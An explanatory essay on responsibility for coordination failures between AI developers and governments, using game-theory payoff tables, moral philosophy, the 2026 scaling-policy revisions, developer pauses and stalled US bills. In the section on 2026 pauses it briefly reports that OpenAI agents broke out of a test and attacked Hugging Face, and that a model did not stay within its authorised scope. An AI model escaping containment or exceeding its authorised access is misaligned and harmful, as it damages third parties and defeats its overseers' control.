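# Who is responsible when AI developers and governments fail to agree on safety measures

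## What a coordination failure is, and what it means to be responsible for one

A coordination failure occurs when several parties end up with an outcome that all of them consider worse than one they could have reached by acting together. In AI, the parties are mainly developers, meaning the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and the governments with power over those companies. They may fail to agree on a shared safety measure, such as a limit on how fast anyone builds more capable models or a test that every model must pass before release.

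The problem became practical in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the head of the developer Anthropic, called for slower AI development so that safety research and institutions could catch up (Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, 2026). Leaders of rival developers, including Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists urged the US government to back an international effort to build the necessary tools, while critics warned that government intervention could mostly protect the companies already in the lead. If no agreement follows and a poorly tested model then does serious harm, each developer can blame its rivals and the governments that made no rule, and the governments can blame the developers and one another.

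### Why two developers race

Two developers, A and B, each choose whether to hold back or race. The numbers show how much each developer values each result, with A's value first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 1, 12 |
| A races | 12, 1 | 4, 4 |

If B holds back, A gets 10 by holding back and 12 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by holding back and 4 by racing. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both race and get 4, although each would have got 10 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

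The reward for racing alone might fall from 12 to 9, for example, if the lone racer expects to suffer from the accident that its haste makes likely.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 1, 9 |
| A races | 9, 1 | 4, 4 |

If B races, A still does better by racing. But if B holds back, A now gets 10 by holding back and only 9 by racing. Mutual restraint is therefore stable, because neither developer gains by abandoning it alone. Mutual racing is stable too, and two developers that distrust each other can stay stuck there. This is called a stag hunt, or assurance game.

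Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will hold back. A should hold back when 10*p* + 1(1 − *p*) is greater than 9*p* + 4(1 − *p*), which means A must be more than 75% sure that B will too. In the first game, where the payoff is 12 instead of 9, *p* would have to be greater than 3, which is impossible for a probability. A would therefore race even if it were certain that B would hold back.

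Blame depends a good deal on which game the developers are in. In the first game, a promise between A and B is worth very little without enforcement, because each gains by breaking it. A fine of more than 3 on any developer that races would make holding back the better choice in every case, so the omissions to look for are a government's failure to impose such a fine and a developer's failure to support one. In the second game, no punishment is needed, because each developer will hold back if it has good evidence that the other is doing so. Developers are then at fault for things like turning inspectors away, hiding progress, or never asking the rival what it would do in return.

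### Which game AI developers are playing

The race argument in AI goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In its model, each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first, and its safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. In one case, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster, and skill and risk-taking count about equally. If no team in that case knows how capable anyone is, including itself, the probability of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five.

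In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, applied the argument to companies. They described a "race to the bottom" on safety, in which one company cuts back its testing to move faster and the others do the same to keep up. They also gave the general form of the trust calculation above. They thought drug makers, who also compete on speed, most likely avoid such a race because regulation, liability and the market make them bear more of the cost of unsafe products.

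More recent models suggest that the answer depends on how large the danger is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two developers care only about profit, and a disaster would end the profits of both. When the risk is low, only racing is stable. At intermediate risk both racing and pacing are stable, much as in the second table, and at high risk only pacing is. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a similar result for two states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence. They distinguish a "Preemption" world, where a race is the only stable outcome, from a "Trust" world, where both states prefer a mutual pause but each fears pausing alone. The worse it would be to lose control of the technology, the more conditions favour Trust, while near-equality between the rivals favours Preemption. The paper is an unreviewed preprint, and Roussel and colleagues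 concede that the room for a pause currently looks limited. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) goes further and disputes that racing serves the racer's interest at all, partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race.

In all of these models, the parties act on the danger they perceive. If a developer tells its rivals or a government that the risks are smaller than they are, it can therefore turn a game that trust would solve into one where trust is not enough.

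Neither table covers the possibility that developers prefer the outcome in which everyone is unsafe. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses payoffs under which two unsafe players do better in any single round than two safe ones (2 each against 1 each). Mutual safety can come out ahead only because the risk of disaster builds up over the whole race. Two players who are always safe expect 59 each, and two who are always unsafe expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster, so mutual safety is better once the risk passes about 13%. Developers who put the risk below such a line are not suffering a coordination failure. They are getting the outcome they prefer while other people carry the danger, and they can't excuse it by saying they could not agree. Conversely, a coordination failure is not wrong in itself. Askell and colleagues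 point out that a price war is a collective action problem for the sellers but mostly good for the buyers. Failing to coordinate may deserve blame when it harms outsiders.

Developers interact repeatedly, which bears on what they ought to do. Askell and colleagues expect repetition to help, since each developer can reward restraint and retaliate against a breach. Dasdan (2025) doubts this in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary working paper. He argues that cooperation through repetition needs patient players, no final round, and actions that everyone can observe, and he thinks that AI development fails these conditions.

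The other is secrecy, on which the models seem to conflict. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge of capabilities raises the danger, increasing the chance of disaster from one half to two thirds in the two-team case above. Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain, because a developer can build a larger lead before its rival can respond. The results probably differ because the teams in the 2013 model choose once, while the developers in the 2026 model watch each other and adjust. Real developers adjust too, which favours the later result and gives some ground for treating concealment as a fault.

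### Four ways in which agreement fails

Sometimes every developer would accept a shared limit, but none proposes one. The open letter of March 2023 that asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems drew over 30,000 signatures, according to Roussel and colleagues, but a public letter does not commit any developer to negotiate with another. When no one makes an offer, the fault is divided as widely as it can be, because everyone made the same omission.

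When talks begin and then break down, there are offers and refusals to examine. A party that walked away from fair terms does not bear the same responsibility as one that refused terms designed to weaken it, so judging them requires a record of what each side proposed.

A promise can also be empty if the parties agree on words that rule nothing out. OpenAI's 2018 pledge shows how this might happen. As Askell and colleagues quote it, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most work) before OpenAI did. The pledge does not settle who decides whether a rival is value-aligned, or how close to AGI the rival must be. Those who draft an empty promise are primarily responsible for it, but a government that accepts one in place of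 a rule is partly responsible too.

Finally, a party can break a specific promise. Suppose A and B agree to run a named test before every release, and A releases without it. Responsibility is easiest to assign in this kind of failure, though A may answer that B broke the agreement first. Askell and colleagues note that if the terms are vague, there may be no clear line between keeping an agreement and breaking it. A rival then cannot tell which actions to respond to.

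### What "responsible" can mean

Suppose developers A and B have both publicly favoured a security test, but A skips it because B is about to release a competing model. Criminals then use A's model to shut down a hospital's computers. At least five claims about responsibility might follow.

A's release, the criminals' attack and, less directly, the pressure from B's launch each made a *causal contribution* to the shutdown. Identifying these causes does not yet assign blame to anyone.

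*Backward-looking responsibility* means being rightly blamed or held liable for harm that has already happened. A's executives have it if they knew what the test was for and could have waited. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three conditions that most accounts share: a causal connection to the outcome, knowledge of the possible consequences, and freedom to act otherwise.

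*Legal liability* exists if a court can order A to compensate the hospital. It differs from blame, because some laws make a company pay even if it was not at fault, and a blameworthy company may owe nothing if no law covers what it did.

*Forward-looking responsibility* belongs to whoever ought to act now. That might be A, which can withdraw the model. It might also be a government that did nothing wrong before the attack but is the only body that can require every developer to run the test next time.

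A is *answerable* if someone can require it to explain why it skipped the test and can penalize it if the explanation is poor. A regulator with the power to suspend sales makes A answerable, but a journalist who asks good questions does so only weakly, if at all.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart instead separated role, causal, liability and capacity responsibility, a scheme the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports. Whichever scheme is used, many disputes about AI harms are between people who mean different things by "responsible". For example, a government may have a duty to prevent future harm without being to blame for past harm.

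### When doing nothing counts as a wrong

Much of the relevant conduct in a coordination failure is omission, a failure to do something one could and should have done. Most people do nothing to prevent any given harm, so inaction alone can't make someone responsible for it. Neither a dentist in Lyon nor the national regulator stopped A's release, but only the regulator owes an explanation, because it had a duty to act, knowledge of the danger, and the ability to do something about it.

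A duty may come from an office, from a promise, or from having created the danger. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) argues that ignorance excuses people only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. An executive's failure to foresee a particular mistake does not excuse him if he should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable, as they are when staff have strong incentives to finish fast. Conditions in an AI race are fairly similar.

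Developers will usually argue that they lacked the ability to act otherwise because the race left them no choice. Thompson advises against taking such statements literally. People who make them usually mean that they did not choose their range of options, like Aristotle's sea captain who must throw his cargo overboard or lose the ship. In the first table, A's options against a racing rival are worth 1 and 4. Having such poor options may reduce A's blame for racing, but it doesn't reduce A's responsibility for how it tried to influence those options, such as whether it asked for a law or fought one.

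No party can reach an agreement alone, so "failing to agree" doesn't describe well what any one of them failed to do. But a developer can fail to propose terms, answer a proposal, or admit an inspector, and a government can fail to convene talks or put a bill to a vote. Thompson makes the same point about organisations: if we describe an outcome vaguely, we may find nobody who caused it, but if we describe it specifically, for example as the neglect of a usual precaution, we can often trace it to a person.

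### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson called the central difficulty the problem of many hands. He observed in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) that many officials contribute in many ways to what a government does, which makes it hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for the result. The Therac-25 radiation machine is a standard example from computing. It massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s, and the causes included software errors, inadequate testing, poor interface design and weak follow-up of accident reports. The investigators found it hard to blame a single person, since each lapse might have been harmless without the others.

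Two easy answers are available, and Thompson rejects both. One puts everything on the person at the top, who may have been unable to prevent the harm. The other blames the group as a whole, which treats the careless and the careful alike. The commission that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001 declined to assign individual blame, and Thompson objects that an analysis of this kind is an inadequate guide for later decision makers. He is just as firm about the excuse that someone else would have done it anyway. If it clears one person it clears each of the others in turn, and then no one is responsible. (How an act can count as a cause when the harm would have happened without it is a separate problem, with tests of its own.)

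Thompson (2004), in *The Problem of Many Hands*, holds that officials are personally responsible more often than the usual models suggest. He is sometimes read as saying that responsibility disappears when many people contribute to an outcome, and Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, reply that such "in principle" conclusions are too quick. The two positions are therefore closer than they look. Thompson does accept that after a great disaster, the faults of individuals may add up to less than the harm. For the future, he proposes appointing particular people, independent and well informed, to watch over the structure and correct it, so that everyone knows whom to blame if they do not.

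That remedy suits a ministry or an oil company, where somebody has the authority to make the appointment. Rival developers in several countries have no common superior, and people disagree about who should take on the task. Some think a developer owes the public safe conduct whatever its rivals do, while others think it owes restraint only if its rivals hold back too. Others hold governments primarily responsible because only they can bind every developer in their territory. Still others treat the responsibility as shared and try to decide how much each party bears. Much depends on other disputed questions. Did a developer cause a harm that its rivals would have caused anyway? Can competitors legally agree to slow down? Do voluntary commitments, reporting duties or outside inspection make anyone accountable? Can a court make several developers pay for one injury? Can a state be held responsible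 under international law for failing to regulate or to agree?

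## Two views of a developer's duty: owed regardless of rivals, or only if rivals hold back too

Suppose developer A's tests suggest that its new model could help someone make a biological weapon. Safeguards against this are three months away, and a rival, developer B, will release a similar model next week. On one view, A must wait because the danger comes from its own model, whatever B does. On the other, A must wait only if B does too, because otherwise the public faces the danger anyway and A merely falls behind B.

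From 2023 until February 2026, Anthropic held in its written policy that a developer owes this duty whatever its rivals do. Since then, it has held a position close to the second view, that the duty applies only if rivals hold back too.

### The case for a duty that does not depend on rivals

The people A's model endangers have no part in the race and did not agree to bear the risk. If A has a duty of care, it owes that duty to them directly, and B's misconduct can't cancel it. Similarly, if a haulage firm skips brake inspections because its competitors do, a pedestrian it injures still has a complaint against that firm. Tort law treats appeals to industry custom in roughly this way.

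A developer does lose out if it holds back while a rival races. In the first table above, A then gets 1 instead of 4. But that loss is A's own, while much of the danger from racing falls on outsiders, and we do not normally let people put strangers at serious risk to protect their own earnings.

A developer in the race helped to create it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, and argues that developers raise or lower the danger by how they build and test their models. A developer who believes this can't blame the market for the danger of its own models. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, OpenAI similarly said it "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control, and made no exception for a rival building it first.

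This view needs an account of which risks are too serious to impose on strangers without their consent, since every driver imposes a small one and few people think driving is wrong. A harder problem arises if A's restraint would leave the same strangers in more danger, because they would then have reason to ask A to go ahead.

### The case for a conditional duty

Thomas Hobbes gave the conditional view its classic form in chapter 15 of *Leviathan* (1651). He held that the laws of nature, such as keeping one's agreements, always oblige people to want those laws observed, but oblige people to follow them only when they have enough security that others will too. Someone who kept every promise where nobody else did would "make himself a prey to others". Hobbes added that someone who has that security and still breaks the laws is seeking war.

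Hobbes's argument partly fits developers. In the second table above, A has "enough security" to hold back once it is more than 75% sure that B will too. However, Hobbes was excusing people who would otherwise be destroyed, and whose restraint would mainly have benefited the neighbours who threatened them. A developer that holds back alone may lose customers and investors, and the people it endangers by racing are mostly not its rivals. So self-preservation is a fairly weak excuse for developers. The conditional view needs an argument that going ahead is better for outsiders, and Anthropic has tried to supply one.

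In September 2023, Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework that ties safeguards to what a model can do. As the research organisation GovAI recounts in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

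Anthropic dropped that pledge in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It said the old policy had applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same", and argued that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic kept a list of safeguards that it thinks the whole industry should adopt, but said "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine, in remarks quoted by PC Gamer, that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

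Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the change. It said that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened the case for asking others to act. It also said that governments had moved slowly, and that some of the safeguards planned for more capable models might be impossible for one company to build. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged the highest level of security against theft by states "currently not possible".

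The last of these is a good reason not to promise the safeguard, but not a reason to drop the pause, because the old policy already required Anthropic to stop until its safeguards were ready. Only the claim about rivals supports removing the pause, and that claim is a forecast. Anthropic conceded in the new policy that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", and reported that it had met its existing standard alone and at reasonable cost.

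Anthropic did keep some commitments that depend on what its competitors do.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It is clearly ahead of every competitor | Have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor at or near the frontier has strong safety measures | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
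| One competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

This makes some sense, because if Anthropic is far ahead, nobody can quickly take its place, so it cannot use rivals as an excuse and the duty applies in full. But the table has no row for a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is the case people worry about most. One careless competitor releases Anthropic from the second commitment, and Anthropic itself judges which situation it is in. The version in force from July 2026 keeps the same reasoning, although Anthropic had clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it chooses.

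The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the change as "basically giving up on hard commitments". He also thinks it is better to abandon a commitment openly than to break it quietly later, which seems right. But openness doesn't help anyone who relied on the old pledge, and Anthropic could have written the condition about rivals into the first version.

OpenAI had adopted a narrower condition ten months earlier, when it revised its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Under the revision, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of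 the clause soon afterwards. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company began rewriting the framework in August 2026.

OpenAI's trigger is easier to check than Anthropic's, because a release is a public event. Its weak point is the test of overall risk. Suppose developers A and B each block 95% of attempts at misuse, and developer C releases an equally capable model that blocks 50%. Criminals can now use C's model, so A adds little to the danger if it lowers its own figure to 60%, and A is still more protective than C. B can reason the same way. If C then fixes or withdraws its model, A and B become the main source of danger unless they restore the safeguards they removed.

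### When "someone else will do it" is a good argument

Both policies rely partly on the replacement argument, which holds that if we do not do this, someone else will. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined it in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. In one of his cases, a scientist takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees it would be better if nobody did such work, but points out that someone equally competent will take the job if he refuses. Glover judged acts largely by their results, so he took the argument seriously and asked whether an act really made no difference once its side effects were counted.

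The argument is strongest when only one developer will be chosen. Suppose a government wants a single supplier for a hacking tool, and if A declines, B will sign the same day and deliver something at least as dangerous. A's refusal then protects nobody. A might still refuse. Glover discusses an attitude he takes from the novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said that a lie might come into the world but not through him. The first view of a developer's duty partly reflects this attitude, though it is mainly about what A owes the people at risk, and less about A avoiding personal wrongdoing.

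Even if only one developer will do the work, A needs to be fairly sure that B would step in before it can claim that going ahead is safer. Suppose the chance of disaster is 5% if A does the work and 10% if B does. If A declines and B steps in with probability *q*, the chance of disaster is 10% × *q*, so going ahead is safer only if *q* is above one half.

AI releases usually work differently, because A's model does not take B's off the market. If both go ahead and the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (0.95 × 0.90), or 14.5%, compared with 10% if A stayed out. A's participation would make the world safer only if it reduced B's risk from 10% to below about 5.3%, for instance through safety research that B adopts or by setting an example that B follows.

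Anthropic claims to have influenced its rivals in this way, noting that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its first policy. But they did so after Anthropic had published an unconditional pledge to pause. This is evidence that a developer can influence its rivals, and perhaps that strict promises are a good way to do it, but it gives little support to making the promise conditional.

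Timing also matters, because a rival that would build the same capability would often do so later. If A waits and B reaches the capability six weeks later than A would have, hospitals and software companies get six more weeks to repair their systems.

The argument that a rival would build the model anyway is weakest when every rival uses it. A says that B will build it, and B says the same about A. Both predictions may be correct, but only because each developer is acting on the same argument. As a group, A and B can't say that someone else would have built it, because each is referring to the other. Each also treats the other's conduct as fixed, even though the other is watching and adjusting. At most, then, the argument can excuse A for not pausing alone, but not for failing to suggest that both pause.

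The argument holds only if a third party outside the group would go ahead whatever A and B did. This is one reason China comes up so often. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that not building AI may place it in the hands of authoritarian powers. Whether that is true depends on how far behind the third party is and how much it relies on the leaders' work. If it is a year behind, A and B have room to pause for some months. The third party may also be using the same argument about A and B to justify going ahead.

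A developer might also argue that its own contribution to the race is too small to matter. Glover answered this kind of argument with a story about a hundred bandits who raid a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans. Each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, so no bandit noticeably harms anyone, but together they empty every bowl. Glover concluded that we should count a tiny share of a large harm as part of that harm. A developer that shortens everyone's testing time by a few days is in much the same position as a bandit.

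### What happened when developers held back in 2026

People who hold the conditional view predict that if a careful developer holds back, a less careful one will take the lead. There is now a little evidence to test this prediction, because several developers held back in 2026 without any binding agreement.

OpenAI's restraint came after its agents broke out of a test in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In September it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost", though it did not say how large. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to its flagship model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes this as taking more time to meet its safety standards. Reuters had reported in September that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's new monitoring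 also used extra computing power, an overhead Constantin put at about 20%.

In August, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In September, Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns, according to the Indian outlet ETV Bharat, though he implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

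Anthropic went further in November, when Amodei announced that it would delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks for its next model. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes the passage explaining that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to secure its weights, the files a thief would need to copy it. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

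Rivals kept releasing models in the meantime. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* records that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, the same month as OpenAI's pause, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. On November 18, OpenAI was still citing GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it had held back.

This is only weak evidence of replacement. Developers prepare releases well in advance, so a launch in September was very probably not a response to a pause in September. The company that kept releasing had also restricted its own training that summer, so it is hard to call it the careless rival in Anthropic's argument. The pauses we know about lasted weeks, which is too short for the lead to change hands for long. Nobody has tried a year-long pause, which would be a real test.

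The episodes count against the claim that no developer can hold back alone and stay competitive. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back alone, and both were still at the frontier afterwards. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei later said, in a post that Tech Trenches quotes, that this probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". So a leading developer can evidently hold back and stay competitive, though it may lose a significant part of its lead.

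It is harder to tell whether one developer's restraint encouraged the others. Several of them slowed down within about four months, which we'd expect if each became more confident in the rest, but also if the same incidents had frightened them all. Companies also have commercial reasons, apart from any duty to the public, to fix a model that ignores its limits before selling it. Anthropic's November delay is a somewhat better test of duty because no incident forced it, but protecting model weights from thieves also protects Anthropic's investment.

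Outsiders may also be unable to confirm the delay. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. In a filing on October 26, before its shares began trading, the company had already told prospective investors about a delay of more than a month. The newsletter accepts that something in the schedule changed, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay.

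### What a conditional duty still requires

Hobbes thought that a lack of security excuses people from acting on the law of nature, but that they must still want everyone to keep it. A developer that justifies its speed by pointing to its rivals therefore has to try to change the situation it complains about.

A developer that will hold back only if its rivals do must first offer them terms. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, did this in November when he proposed industry-wide limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). OpenAI then suggested that developers should show they can monitor their models before passing a first threshold. That is more specific than a call to slow down, although OpenAI did not say where the threshold should lie. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head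 of global policy, said in September that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks, but he gave no details, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026).

A developer's offer to hold back if its rivals do can be self-serving. Aidan Gomez, who heads the smaller developer Cohere, argued that calls for stricter safety could help the leading companies stay ahead and write the rules for everyone else. A reasonable check is whether the developer would accept its own terms if it were in second or fifth place.

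The terms should also state how much assurance would be enough. In the second table above, let *x* be A's payoff from racing alone. A should hold back once its confidence that B will hold back exceeds 3/(13 − *x*). This threshold is 75% when *x* is 9 and about 97% when *x* is 9.9. A developer that asks for near certainty therefore shows that it values racing alone almost as much as mutual restraint. Anthropic's policy requires "strong evidence" about all relevant competitors but does not define what would count.

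Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the offer is serious, and then negotiate. Amodei rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would resume development as slowly as possible without losing. The duty is still conditional, but the leader has to go first. A short pause poses little risk to the leader and may show whether the other side will respond. Lifland thinks it would be only a first step, because making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead.

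A developer must also let others check its own conduct. OpenAI complained that it was making safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". Its rivals can say the same of OpenAI, and no developer can fairly demand evidence that it refuses to give. OpenAI has begun to publish the perplexity of its models over time, although the figures are commercially sensitive. This helps, but rivals can compare the figures only if everyone measures them on the same text and in the same way. Anthropic's newest rule is harder to check. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making future models more capable, but may use it for safety research. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety research.

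Finally, a developer can't say it would hold back if everyone had to and then lobby against reasonable rules that would make everyone do so. If it does, it is partly responsible for the lack of common restraint and can no longer use that as an excuse.

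## The view that governments are primarily responsible

Some AI developers say they would hold back if every developer had to. Only a government can impose that rule, so many people conclude that governments bear most of the responsibility for the harm that follows when no such rule exists.

1. Only a government can change the payoffs for every developer at once. A can't impose on B the fine that would stop the race in the first table above, and B can't impose it on A.
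2. Governments claim this power for themselves. Nobody else may search a company against its will or forbid it to sell a product.
3. The people at risk can't protect themselves. A hospital patient can't test the model that criminals will use against the hospital, and refusing to buy it makes her no safer.
4. One developer's carelessness exposes people to that developer's models, while a government's inaction exposes them to everyone's. So the government's failure weighs more than any one developer's.

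The first three steps are good reasons to think governments ought to act now, which is forward-looking responsibility. The fourth step is about blame and needs more support. Officials are to blame for past inaction only if they knew enough about the danger and had no good reason to wait. Even if the government's failure is worse than any single developer's, it may not be worse than all the developers' failures combined.

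### Who holds this view

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not ask for a stop or a pause. The race might continue even if a government granted the whole request, so the government failure they had in mind was a failure to prepare the tools for pacing it.

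The signatories added that countries face the same competitive pressure. This complicates the first step of the argument, because the US government can fine every developer on its territory but can't fine one in China. It therefore competes with foreign rivals as developers compete with each other. If it uses that competition as an excuse, it also takes on the duties that go with the excuse, such as offering terms and letting others check its conduct.

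OpenAI responded that it hoped to contribute to work "led by the U.S. government", according to *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026). John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works at the developer Thinking Machines, also signed, but he wanted developers to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. His position seems right, because developers can work out how to measure compliance with a limit even if only a government can enforce it.

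In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared the most capable models to airplanes and said the government should be able to block their release. Qualified third parties would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the tests revealed an unacceptable risk, the government could stop the release, subject to protections against political favouritism.

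Amodei said he had not asked for this in 2023 or 2024 because regulators often lack the information to make good rules, and a technology's effects are hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. He said Anthropic had the same problem with its own safety framework, where requirements that turn out to matter very little can take up 95% of the compliance effort. Anthropic therefore supported laws that made developers disclose their tests and incidents. By 2026, Amodei thought that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that could find serious weaknesses in software, had shown beyond doubt that the danger was real.

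This account partly excuses the government as well. If the head of a leading developer thought in 2024 that strict rules might miss the real risks, it is hard to blame Congress for not passing them that year. The excuse weakens as the evidence grows, and in Amodei's view it was no longer valid by the middle of 2026. People who called for a pause in 2023 would say it stopped being valid much earlier.

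Sarah Myers West, who advised the Federal Trade Commission on AI, said that self-regulation had consistently "failed to work", according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*. Graham Steele, a former assistant secretary of the Treasury, warned that companies can pressure evaluators they employ or hire. The Biden administration obtained the first voluntary safety promises from developers but also asked Congress for legislation, so it evidently did not expect promises to be enough.

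### What the US government did

In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that, among other things, required developers to share safety test results with the federal government. A president can revoke an executive order, and Congress passed nothing more durable. In 2024 a bipartisan group of senators recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards, but little followed, according to AP's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation but Trump, Congress are not rushing* (2026).

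Donald Trump repealed the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. He replaced it with one that aimed to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", as the R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) recounts. His administration turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which puts more emphasis on promoting the industry.

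Trump's allies in Congress then tried to stop states from regulating AI. They failed in 2025, mainly because other Republicans objected, according to Semafor. That December, he signed an order telling federal agencies to sue states whose AI laws were "onerous" and to restrict those states' access to some federal funds, as Mollenkamp reports in *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics*.

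Before the December order, the federal government could say that it had merely declined to act. With the order, it also holds back the states, which is worse than inaction, and it can no longer say that they are free to act themselves. The order would be easier to defend if it had come with a federal safety rule to replace the state laws.

Another order in June 2026 allowed the government to review powerful new models for up to 30 days before release, but only if the developer agreed. Two months later, according to Fortune (2026), the administration announced that it had finished the framework for these reviews but did not disclose what was in it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reportedly seen a draft and sent in edits.

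Members of Congress proposed several binding laws during 2026.

| Bill | Main terms | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Emergency Button Act (Kennedy, Republican) | Developers must be able to shut down an advanced model, and decide for themselves when to do so | Rand Paul objected on September 16 |
| AI Safety Board bill (Warner, Democrat) | A board sets enforceable standards and gets access to new models at least 45 days before release; developers report incidents within 30 days, or 72 hours if national security is in imminent danger | Ted Cruz objected on September 29 |
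| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte, Republican, and Trahan, Democrat) | Developers publish plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and accept independent review | No floor vote; Trahan is rewriting it |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu, Democrat, and Moran, Republican) | The Homeland Security Department can order a slowdown or shutdown | Still in committee in late November |

Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected to Mark Warner's bill for mandatory safety reviews on September 29, while executives were signing a voluntary safety accord with Trump. Warner had asked for unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill without the usual steps unless a senator objects. Some people say Cruz stopped mandatory reviews that day, but his objection blocked only this shortcut. Even if the Senate had passed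 the bill, it would still have needed the House's approval and Trump's signature.

Legislation had also stalled in committee, the ordinary route. Cruz chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, where he had been negotiating his own AI safety bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. On the morning of the objection, Everett and Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) that those talks had reached a standstill and that the committee would not act before the November elections. Cruz told them he was frustrated by this.

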